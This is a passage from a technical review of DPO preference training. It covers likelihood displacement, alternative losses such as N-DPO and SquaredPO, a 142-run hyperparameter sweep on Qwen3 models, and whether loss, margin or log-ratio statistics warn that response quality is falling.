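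Since the refusal rate rose, the benefit of filtering can't come only from having trained less. It may come from preventing displacement, or from keeping the pairs in which the desired behaviour is clearest. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses tend to have high scores, so the filter mostly keeps pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies, which makes the preferred behaviour easier to distinguish.

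Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO usually improves models there. When both responses in a pair are refusals, probability can shift to their obvious opposite, compliance. Many different summaries can be good, so a shift away from the preferred one may do no harm. The results on refusals therefore can't establish that displacement caused the decline on the Reddit summaries.

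### A few tokens account for much of the fall

A response can become much less probable even when the probabilities of most of its tokens change little. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for one epoch and calculated the log-ratio of each token. Most log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10, which means that token had become about 22,000 times less likely.

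If the log-ratios followed a normal distribution with about 95% of them in that range, the lowest of 300 would usually be around −3.6. The outliers in this model are much more extreme than that, so the number of values alone doesn't explain them.

Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens, of which 199 have a log-ratio of +0.02 and one has a log-ratio of −10. The total is about −6, so the response has only 0.25% of its original probability, even though every token but one has become slightly more likely. Im and colleagues think this concentration of the drop in so few tokens is why DPO can improve a model's responses while displacement is under way. If the outlier was a poor or unusual word, making it less likely may do no harm.

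They attribute the outliers to the way gradients treat unlikely tokens. A push against a token lowers its logit by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and almost 1 for a token with a probability of 0.1%. A token that is already rare therefore keeps receiving nearly the full push, which weakens only when the margin of the whole pair grows.

### What the remedies change

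If displacement causes the decline, preventing it should produce better models. Researchers have tried several changes to the loss:

- **An added likelihood term** rewards the model for keeping the preferred response probable, as supervised fine-tuning does. With a weight of 1 and β = 0.1, it starts out pushing the preferred response up 20 times as hard as DPO does, and it doesn't weaken as the margin grows.
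- **DPOP** subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred response falls below its reference probability.
- **DPO-Shift**, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor slightly below 1.
- **Bounded DPO**, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, introduced, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that and the reference probability. If the mixture is half and half, lowering the rejected response can add at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the margin.
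- **SquaredPO**, which Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, introduced, divides β by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, separately for each response. The value of β therefore rises as a response becomes less probable.
- **N-DPO**, from Im and colleagues, averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response and penalises any change in the combined probability of the pair.

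The two policies with a margin of 5 from the first section show how some of these losses differ. One has log-ratios of +1 and −4, and the other, which has undergone displacement, has log-ratios of −6 and −11. Each loss has its own substitute for the margin:

| Loss | Log-ratios +1 and −4 | Log-ratios −6 and −11 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5 | 5 |
| DPOP, penalty weight 1 | 5 | −1 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
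| Bounded DPO, half and half | 1.7 | −5.3 |
| SquaredPO | 219 | about 656,000 |

DPOP, DPO-Shift and bounded DPO favour the first policy, as does adding a separate likelihood term to the loss. SquaredPO gives a lower loss to the displaced policy, so its protection must come from something else, most likely how quickly its margin grows. At β = 0.01, if the preferred response stays at its reference probability, the push has practically vanished by the time the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −6. SquaredPO therefore limits margins as well as displacement, and its results can't separate the two explanations.

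N-DPO's penalty acts mainly on unlikely tokens because they have the largest gradients, although N-DPO doesn't set a separate target for each token. In Im and colleagues' experiment, N-DPO made the lowest log-ratios much less extreme and left the overall distribution of token log-ratios almost unchanged.

### Whether the remedies improve quality

Im and colleagues compared four of these losses after one epoch on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

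| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

The likelihood term and DPOP, which both act directly to keep preferred responses probable, did worse than ordinary DPO with every model, while N-DPO did better. N-DPO also did better than DPO on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where Llama's average rose by 3.0 points with N-DPO and fell by 3.3 with DPO. Limiting extreme changes therefore seems to help, but directly pushing up the probability of preferred responses can do more harm than displacement.

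Cho and colleagues found smaller differences, mostly in the other direction. They trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions:

| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

Bounded DPO also scored highest on a test of school mathematics, at 30.0% compared with 27.5% for DPO. But each configuration was run only once, and with 541 test prompts the standard error of each IFEval score is nearly 2 points. In the paper's separate experiment on training dynamics, DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses, while bounded DPO raised the probability of the preferred one. That experiment used 1% of the data for 100 epochs, so it doesn't show what happens in a first pass.

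DPO-Shift provides a more informative test because its factor controls how much displacement occurs. In one comparison, the tokens of preferred test responses had a typical probability of about 22% with a factor of 0.95, compared with 5% under DPO. Yet this factor didn't improve on DPO's MT-Bench score for either model Yang and colleagues tested. Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with DPO-Shift and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Of the 16 schedules they tried for the factor, 7 beat DPO with Llama and 3 with Qwen. A factor of 0.5, which suppresses displacement most strongly, gave the lowest score for both models.

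In a different comparison, a judge preferred DPO-Shift's responses to DPO's when the factor was close to 1. But the judge also saw the dataset's preferred response and was told to reward closeness to it, which favours any method that keeps that response probable.

Yang and colleagues also tried a factor of 1.05, and Llama soon produced unreadable text. With a factor above 1, lowering both log-ratios equally widens the margin, so training directly rewards displacement. If both log-ratios fall to −100, for example, the margin rises to 5. The collapse shows how destructive unlimited displacement can be, but ordinary DPO does not reward displacement in this way.

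Pipano and colleagues come closest to testing the decline itself. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four epochs at β = 0.01, updating only a small set of added weights, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After the first epoch, SquaredPO had lowered the probability of preferred responses less than DPO had, but its win rate was no better until later epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later epoch with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO.

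These results fit the view that displacement does harm over repeated passes better than the view that it causes decline within the first. They are weak evidence, however, because neither method clearly improved on the starting model in the first epoch, which left little improvement to lose, and the researchers measured win rates only at the end of each epoch. SquaredPO's steady 51% may also mean that it had hardly changed what the model wrote.

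### What rejected responses may contribute

All the remedies are based on the assumption that the push against rejected responses needs restraint, but Wang and colleagues give a reason to be careful about this. They split DPO's update into the part that raises the probability of preferred responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones, and asked which part moves the model towards the responses it gives after training.

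To do this, they took the final model's responses to held-out prompts as *endpoints*. At each earlier checkpoint, they calculated whether a small step along each part of the update would raise or lower the probability of these endpoints. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and used two sets of prompts, one from UltraFeedback and one from the Anthropic helpfulness data.

On the UltraFeedback prompts, the push towards preferred responses accounted for most of the effect. On the Anthropic prompts, this push at first moved Pythia towards its endpoints while the push against rejected responses moved it away, but these effects later reversed. Qwen showed a similar change. Wang and colleagues suggest that rejected responses may help DPO generalise to new kinds of prompt later in training. They also report that adjusting the strength of the two pushes during training gave better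 results in preference training, reasoning and tool use than the usual fixed balance.

If they are right, weakening the push against rejected responses throughout training could remove something useful along with the displacement. That might explain why DPO-Shift did worst with its smallest factor. But an endpoint is what the final model writes, and Wang and colleagues note that moving towards it doesn't in itself mean better performance. If the final model had got worse, the same measurements would show rejected responses spreading the decline to new prompts.

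## The view that settings and data decide

In the explanations so far, the loss is at fault. A more practical view is that the loss is good enough, and that early decline comes mainly from too high a learning rate, an unsuitable β or unsuitable pairs. Some history in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* supports this. DPO appeared in May 2023, but Zephyr, the first popular model trained with it, followed only in October, after people had found the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". Lambert also thinks the choice of loss matters far less than the starting model and the data.

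In the tool-use runs of *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, settings determined whether the model improved or collapsed. If this view is right, a decline within the first pass is a sign of poor tuning, and developers who tune well should rarely see one.

### How far a run travels

In plain gradient descent, one step on a pair changes its margin by about

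$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,G,$$

where η is the learning rate and $G$ is the squared length of the margin's gradient, which measures how sensitive the margin is to the weights. Treat $G$ as constant, and let $S$ be $G$ times the learning rate times the number of steps. Adding up many small steps then gives

$$\Delta + \frac{e^{\beta\Delta}-1}{\beta} = \beta S.$$

The learning rate and the number of steps appear only in $S$, so doubling either has the same effect. β appears on both sides because it scales every push and also sets the margin at which pushes fade. These are the margins that the formula predicts:

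| β | Margin at S = 1,000 | Margin at S = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

The margin is largest at an intermediate β, as in Kruzhilov's experiments. Doubling the learning rate doubles the margin at β = 0.01 but adds only about 10% at β = 1. A small β therefore makes the result much more sensitive to the learning rate and the length of the run.

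This may explain why people describe β in opposite ways. Lambert says that β sets the KL distance by balancing the penalty for moving away against the reward, while *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences. In this simple model, raising β moves the policy further until β reaches a certain value, and raising it beyond that holds the policy back.

The model leaves out a lot, including conflicting labels and the effect of one pair's update on another pair's margin. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam largely cancels β's effect on speed, and each of its steps moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The sum of the learning rates over all steps, or *learning-rate budget*, is therefore a rough guide to how far the weights can move. The Pythia runs, for example, had a budget of about 0.0003 for the whole epoch, equivalent to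 about 644 steps at the full rate of $5\times10^{-7}$.

Kruzhilov found a threefold gap in KL divergence between two runs with matching losses. On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia, the gap was about tenfold.

### A sweep of 142 runs

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of how much settings matter. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public dataset. Each run lasted one epoch of about 2,030 steps, with 128 pairs per step. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of the run and then fell steadily to zero.

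The researchers trained every model at the same nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added further settings at each Qwen3 size, for a total of 70 runs. They also trained three Llama models on Dolci and repeated the nine settings for all five Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback. Training and evaluation took nearly 12,000 GPU-hours.

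The researchers evaluated the models on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks, on which a judge model compared responses: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating based on comparisons with other models. The other seven had fixed answers or rules and tested abilities such as mathematics, common sense and following explicit instructions. To combine benchmarks with different scales, they calculated how many standard deviations each score was above or below the average for that model size, then averaged the results.

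At 4B, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best model should win about 84% of comparisons with the worst. The worst settings left the model below the supervised model it started from. DPO improved on the supervised model by 176 points, presumably at the best setting. If so, the worst model was about 119 points below the supervised model and would win about a third of comparisons with it.

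Two judge models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, ranked the settings similarly for models of 1.7B parameters or more, where the rank correlation between their combined chat rankings was at least 0.90. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) For the smallest model, at 0.6B, the correlation was −0.27, so its chat results are little evidence of which settings are best.

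### Larger models preferred lower learning rates

These were the best settings at each size, with learning rates in millionths:

| Qwen3 size | Best for chat | Best for the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 (highest tried), β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.02 | 8 (highest tried), β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.4 (lowest tried), β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.4 (lowest tried), β = 0.01 | 4 (highest tried), β = 0.01 |
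| 14B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4 (highest tried), β = 0.02 |

For chat, the best learning rate fell by a factor of ten between 1.7B and 4B. When Mahadik and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the scores at each size, the estimated best rate rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then declined up to 14B. They say this pattern describes five models and warn against using it to predict the best rate for another size. The best rate for chat also declined with size in the Llama models, from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 1B to 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 3B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 8B, though the 8B model is from an older release.

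Small models did best with the highest learning rates in the Qwen3 sweep, which is hard to reconcile with the Pythia experiment. There, at one fixed learning rate, the 1B model moved furthest from its reference policy and declined soonest, which suggests that small models need the lowest learning rates. The two experiments used different model families and data, so model size alone probably doesn't determine how much training a model can take before it gets worse.

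The gap between the two columns also suggests that high learning rates did not damage the larger models in every respect. At 8B and 14B, the learning rate that gave the best results on the other benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat. A learning rate high enough to damage the model generally would probably have lowered both groups of scores.

No single learning-rate budget suits every model, either. The researchers also tried rates of 0.1 and 0.08 millionths at 14B, and both did worse on chat than 0.4 millionths. Over the epoch, a rate of 0.4 millionths gives a budget of about 0.0004, and 0.1 millionths gives 0.0001. The 14B model therefore still benefited from a budget above 0.0001, whereas most of the loosely constrained 6.9B Pythia runs scored best at the quarter mark, when they had used only about 0.00005.

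### Settings did not transfer

Developers often reuse settings that worked for a smaller model. In the sweep, this sometimes worked and sometimes gave nearly the worst result of any setting tested. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice by its *regret*, which is 0 for the best setting in a group and 1 for the worst. Across all eleven benchmarks, the best shared setting at 1.7B had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, while the best at 0.6B had a regret of only 0.287 at 8B. The direction of transfer also mattered, with a regret of 0.028 when the best 8B setting was used at 4B and 0.222 when the best 4B setting was used at 8B.

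On chat, rankings of the nine shared settings were similar for the two smallest models and similar among the three largest, but every correlation between those groups was negative. Rankings were also negatively correlated between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are about the same size but from different families (−0.40 across all benchmarks).

Some of this instability may be noise. Each setting had a single training seed, and with only nine settings, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty. However, noise is less likely to explain the differences between datasets, which were large and became more consistent at larger sizes:

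| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret from using Dolci's best on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 | 1.00 |

These are the best of the nine shared settings across all benchmarks. Learning rates are given in millionths. For the 8B and 14B models, each dataset's best setting was the worst for the other dataset.

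The number of steps may explain part of this. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so an epoch takes about 470 steps. At 8B and 14B, a rate of 4 millionths over 470 steps on UltraFeedback gives a learning-rate budget of about 0.0009, and a rate of 1 millionth over 2,030 steps on Dolci gives about 0.0010. The preferred learning rates differ by a factor of four, but the budgets are almost the same. For the smaller models, the budget was lower on UltraFeedback, but the best learning rate there was the highest in the nine settings tried, so a higher one might have done better. This arithmetic doesn't explain why the preferred β also changed. A run on UltraFeedback with four times as many steps, or on a quarter of Dolci, would show how much of the difference comes from the data themselves.

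### Choosing settings by loss or by short runs

Validation loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide for choosing settings. When Mahadik and colleagues selected the setting with the lowest validation loss at each model size, the average regret was 0.62 on chat, 0.50 on the other benchmarks and 0.53 overall. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

One possible reason is that losses at different values of β are not comparable. The researchers therefore compared learning rates separately at each β, but the correlation between low loss and high overall scores still ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. A model's accuracy in ordering its training pairs predicted overall scores very well for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but poorly for the larger ones.

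In a preliminary experiment, they used an automated search to try 20 settings at each size and minimise validation loss. The chosen settings did fairly well on the benchmarks without a judge (average regret 0.16) but less well on chat (0.39). Low validation loss may therefore be a better sign of abilities such as reasoning than of how much a judge likes the responses.

Short runs were more useful. After 600 steps, about 30% of the epoch, the overall rankings correlated with the final rankings at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the setting that led at step 600 was also the best at the end. On UltraFeedback, chat rankings after about 30% of the epoch correlated with the final ones at 0.65 to 0.85.

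For two of the three Llama models, the setting that led after 20% of the epoch also finished first. But the rankings could fluctuate. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 after 20% of the epoch and rose to 0.72 by 30%. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using early results to decide which runs to continue, without setting a fixed point at which to stop the others.

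These results are less surprising because the learning rate fell during training. By step 600, a run had gone through about 45% of its total learning rate, summed over all steps, so the models were much closer to their final state than the share of steps completed suggests.

### Whether scores fell during the runs

The sweep included a checkpoint every 200 steps, a much finer spacing than the four intermediate checkpoints of the 2024 experiment. But the published curves show how the ranking of settings changes, and that ranking can stay the same while every model gets worse. Mahadik and colleagues have released the scores needed to plot each run's chat score against steps, which would show where the runs peaked.

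Even without those plots, the final results show that some runs got worse during the first pass. Every 4B run began at the supervised model, and the worst ended below it after one epoch. These runs probably had high learning rates, since the 4B model did best on chat at the lowest rate. This is evidence from a newer model and a different dataset that one pass can do harm, but the final results don't show whether quality fell from the start or improved first.

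At step 200, the chat rankings for the 8B and 14B models matched the final ones poorly. This would happen if runs with high learning rates led at first and then fell behind. But the warm-up had only just ended, and the runs had used about a tenth of their budget, so the models may instead have been too similar to rank.

### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

On this view, the data are also to blame. Some pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality, so the label may be wrong or depend on something trivial. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, studied this with UltraFeedback, where a language model has rated every response. They measured each pair's difficulty by the gap between its two ratings, which they call a margin (unrelated to Δ). About half the pairs had a gap of less than 1 point.

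They divided the pairs into three groups by rating gap, took 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The smaller the gap, the lower the model scored on AlpacaEval 2. With smaller gaps, the training loss also fell more slowly and the implicit rewards of the two responses separated less.

The model may have scored lower after training on the hard pairs because it had changed less, so this result doesn't establish that hard pairs do harm. At the study's usual batch size of 128, 5,000 pairs provide only about 39 steps, and the model learned more slowly from the hard pairs.

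In a smaller experiment, Pang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 10.2% before training to 6.3% when both responses were good and 7.6% when both were poor. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% with good responses and 1.9% with poor ones. Uninformative pairs can therefore make a model worse than it was before training, but they don't always.

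Their proposed method, MixDPO, keeps the hard pairs but uses them differently. It first applies DPO to the easier pairs, in order from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the 7,387 hardest pairs. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
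| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs with the least predicted displacement | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, with one tenth of the pairs misplaced | 8.7% | 30.3% |
| MixDPO, with about 31,000 pairs treated as hard | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Discarding the pairs most likely to cause displacement, according to the CHES score, did not help. MixDPO did better than DPO, but the improvement was fragile. When the researchers swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, the length-controlled win rate fell below that of ordinary DPO. MixDPO also scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6% against 20.4%). Its ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was much higher than its length-controlled one, so longer responses probably account for much of the gain.

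Even if hard pairs harm the model, they don't easily explain why its quality would rise and then fall. Training code normally shuffles the data, so the last quarter of an epoch contains about the same mix of pairs as the first.

Hard pairs could still gain influence as training continues, because DPO pushes hardest on the pairs the policy orders wrongly. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and training has brought the margin to +30 on correctly labelled pairs and −30 on wrongly labelled ones. At β = 0.1, the wrong labels account for 69% of the total push, up from 10% at the start. At β = 0.01, they account for only 13%. This mechanism should therefore be weakest at a small β, but the decline in the Pythia runs was clearest at a small β.

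### Why better settings are not a full explanation

The sweep shows that careful tuning can prevent most of the decline in quality. A 4B model with good settings finished well above its starting point, while one with bad settings finished below it. If quality declines, it therefore makes sense to try a lower learning rate before changing the loss function.

However, choosing settings by their final scores favours runs that happen to end near their peak, as Thomson Reuters' search for a data mixture probably did. A lower learning rate could work like early stopping, by ending the run before the policy has gone too far. One could test this by comparing the best checkpoint of a fast run with the last checkpoint of a slow run at the same KL divergence. If their quality is about equal, the settings mainly control when a run reaches its peak. If the slow run is clearly better, a high learning rate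 does additional damage.

It is also unclear what makes a value of β unsuitable. A small β was associated with an early peak in the Pythia runs, but a β of 0.01, the smallest value in the sweep, gave the best overall score on Dolci at every Qwen3 size. The same value did best in Qu and colleagues' comparison of DPO runs.

The main gap in this view is that it doesn't explain why the loss can keep improving while the responses get worse. When a learning rate is too high in the ordinary sense, the loss itself becomes unstable or stops improving. Barla and colleagues found that even on held-out pairs, checkpoints with a higher DPO loss could have better win rates. Settings can determine how soon the responses start to get worse as the loss improves, but the reason this happens at all has to involve the loss or how the model generalises from the pairs.

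## Which training statistics give warning

Developers can record several statistics during training at almost no extra cost, including the loss, the margin and the share of pairs that the policy orders correctly. If one of these reliably changed before the responses got worse, there would be no need to sample and judge responses at every checkpoint. Each of the four views implies a different early sign:

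| If the decline comes from | One should first see |
|---|---|
| margins pushed too far | margins on new pairs still growing after accuracy on them has levelled off |
| responses the loss leaves uncontrolled | both responses in a pair losing probability while the policy's own responses move away from the reference policy |
| lowered rejected responses dragging preferred ones down | the log-ratio of preferred responses falling |
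| unsuitable settings or data | loss and margin changing unusually fast, or erratically, from the first steps |

Measuring how far the policy's own responses have moved requires sampling from it, but the other signs need only the stored pairs. A fall in the probability of preferred responses fits both the second and third rows, so it isn't enough by itself to tell which view is right.

### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

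The DPO loss can fall during training without the win rate improving, so watching the loss is not enough. Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO lacks *win-rate correspondence*, the property that an improvement in the training objective always means an improvement in win rate.

DPO's loss weights responses by how often they occur in the dataset, not by how often the policy writes them. The loss can therefore fall while the policy moves probability to worse responses that appear in no preference pair. This can happen even if the starting model wrote all the data, because the policy's responses may change during training.

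The other reason would remain even if developers could draw fresh responses at every step and knew exactly how often raters preferred each one. In an example from the paper, raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 93% of the time. Each comparison sets a response from the policy against one from the reference policy, and β is 1:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference |
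|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% |
| First policy | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 51% |
| Second policy | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.86 | 78% |

(The paper prints 0.51 and 0.78 as the losses of the two trained policies, but these are their win rates. The losses in the table are recalculated.)

The first policy has hardly changed, and its loss is just below the starting value. The second writes the best response most of the time and wins far more often, yet its loss is well above the starting value. Its log-ratios imply that raters would choose A over B more than 99.9% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. They also imply that raters would almost always choose C over B, when raters slightly prefer B. The loss penalises both errors heavily, but the errors barely lower the policy's win rate because it almost never writes B.

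DPO's loss uses $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ as an estimate of the raters' preference probability, which is correct only for the ideal policy. The loss can therefore be lowest for the best policy and still be lower for the worse of two imperfect policies, and all checkpoints from the middle of a run are imperfect. The problem may well be worse at a small β, where the ideal policy is usually further from the starting point.

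A lower DPO loss can come with both a lower win rate and a higher KL divergence from the reference policy, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises KL divergence. Zhang and Ranganath also give an example of this, with the same raters and reference policy. One policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 7% and 33%, and another with 56%, 43% and 1%. The first has the lower loss (0.59 rather than 0.64), but it has a slightly lower win rate and a slightly higher KL divergence.

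These examples prove that a mismatch is possible, but not that it is common in real training. In the same paper, Zhang and Ranganath also trained Pythia-2.8B by reinforcement learning to maximise several forms of win rate directly, scoring the policy's own responses during training. Across 72 combinations of dataset, objective, β and preference model, runs with a better training loss tended to have a better win rate on test prompts. If the two were unrelated, a rank correlation this strong would arise less than once in 10,000 times. Many of the runs had failed to train properly, and win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, a wide spread that makes a correlation easier to find. Still, a training loss seems to be more informative when it is computed on the policy's own responses.

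### Loss and accuracy in real runs

Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against loss, and also against accuracy, for each checkpoint in their Pythia runs. Accuracy is the share of pairs to which the policy gives a positive margin. With DPO and SLiC, they found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate. With IPO, they found a weak positive correlation, but it disappeared among models of the same size. It arose because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. The results for loss were similar, unlike in pretraining, where a lower loss normally goes with a better model.

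The published results include plots but no correlation coefficients, so "little or no" is a judgement by eye. Sampling error of about 3 percentage points in each win rate would also make a weak relation harder to see. And the plots combine runs with different β values, whose losses aren't on the same scale.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a statistic is uninformative, either. Suppose five successive checkpoints have losses of 0.69, 0.65, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.53, and win rates of 40%, 50%, 54%, 50% and 40%. The correlation is exactly zero, even though each loss corresponds to a single win rate. But the loss curve alone doesn't show that the win rate peaks at a loss of 0.61. A developer would have to know that from earlier runs, and it probably wouldn't hold for a new one, since Kruzhilov's two runs with nearly identical validation losses had win rates about 14 points apart.

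Accuracy also counts a pair as correct whether the margin is 0.1 or 50, so it can stay level while the policy moves a long way. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* studied a stricter measure, *ranking accuracy*, which is the share of pairs where the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, without dividing by the reference policy's probabilities. Most of the preference-trained models it examined had a ranking accuracy below 60%. Ranking accuracy rose with win rate while a model was close to its reference policy, but the relation didn't hold further away. It would therefore be less reliable later in a run, when a warning is more likely to be needed.

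The usual test for overfitting doesn't help during the first pass. In supervised training, developers stop when the held-out loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. But at that stage every training pair is new to the policy, and the code computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights, so the training loss is practically a held-out loss. The two curves should stay close together whether or not the responses are getting worse.

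Over several passes the curves can separate, but the lowest held-out loss may still not identify the best checkpoint. Barla and colleagues report that DPO declined after a few epochs in their UltraFeedback runs, and that stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint. They conclude that early stopping does not effectively prevent over-optimisation. Their evidence supports this only for stopping by loss, because a developer who stopped by win rate would have kept the best one. Validation loss did no better at choosing between settings in the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues.

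### Why preferred responses should become less probable

If displacement causes the decline, the log-ratio of preferred responses looks like a natural alarm. Unfortunately, it should also fall in a healthy run.

In the standard recipe, developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses. If this works well, the preferred responses in the data resemble samples from the reference policy. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

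$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The average log-ratio is the negative of the *forward KL divergence*, which averages over the reference policy's responses, whereas the KL divergence used so far averages over the trained policy's. It starts at zero and, because a KL divergence can't be negative, falls below zero as soon as the policy changes in any way.

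For example, suppose two responses are equally common among the preferred responses to a prompt, and the reference policy writes each half the time. If training teaches the policy to write the better one 80% of the time, the log-ratios are $\log 1.6 \approx 0.47$ and $\log 0.4 \approx -0.92$, which average −0.22. The average log-probability of the preferred responses has fallen even though the policy has only improved.

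Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses does harm. They estimated the forward KL from the log-ratios of preferred responses on held-out data and plotted win rate against its square root for finished models and intermediate checkpoints. Win rate first rose and then fell, much as it had with the ordinary KL divergence. They concluded that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement. They are needed by definition when the reference policy exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, because any change to the policy then lowers the likelihood of those responses on average.

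The preferred response's log-ratio is a poor warning signal for the same reason as the loss. It moves in the same direction while the model improves and after it starts getting worse, so the curve doesn't show when quality begins to fall.

The argument changes if the reference policy does not match the preferred responses, for instance because other models wrote them. Let $p$ be the distribution that the preferred responses came from. Then

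$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The average is positive if the trained policy has become a better model of the preferred responses than the reference policy was. It can't exceed the first term, which is small if the reference policy was carefully fine-tuned on the preferred responses. In that case the average can hardly rise, but without such fine-tuning it may be able to rise substantially. The same value can therefore mean different things in two projects, and a developer needs to know how the reference policy was trained to interpret it.

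### A positive log-ratio in tool use

The 2026 study of tool-using models, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, is more favourable to this statistic. Across its 16 DPO configurations, a positive log-ratio for the preferred responses was more informative about the finished model than the margin or the accuracy.

This needn't contradict the Pythia results. A Reddit post has many good summaries, but a given point in a customer-service task may have only one correct action, such as looking up a particular booking. If the preferred response loses probability in that case, the policy is probably moving towards a mistake. The log-ratio could also have had more room to rise, as the formula above allows, because the reference policy matched the preferred responses poorly.

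Sixteen configurations provide little evidence for comparing three statistics, particularly if some runs failed badly, since one or two collapsed models can determine which statistic looks best. A statistic that helps pick the best of several finished models may still not show when one of them began to get worse.

### An experiment with checks every 50 steps

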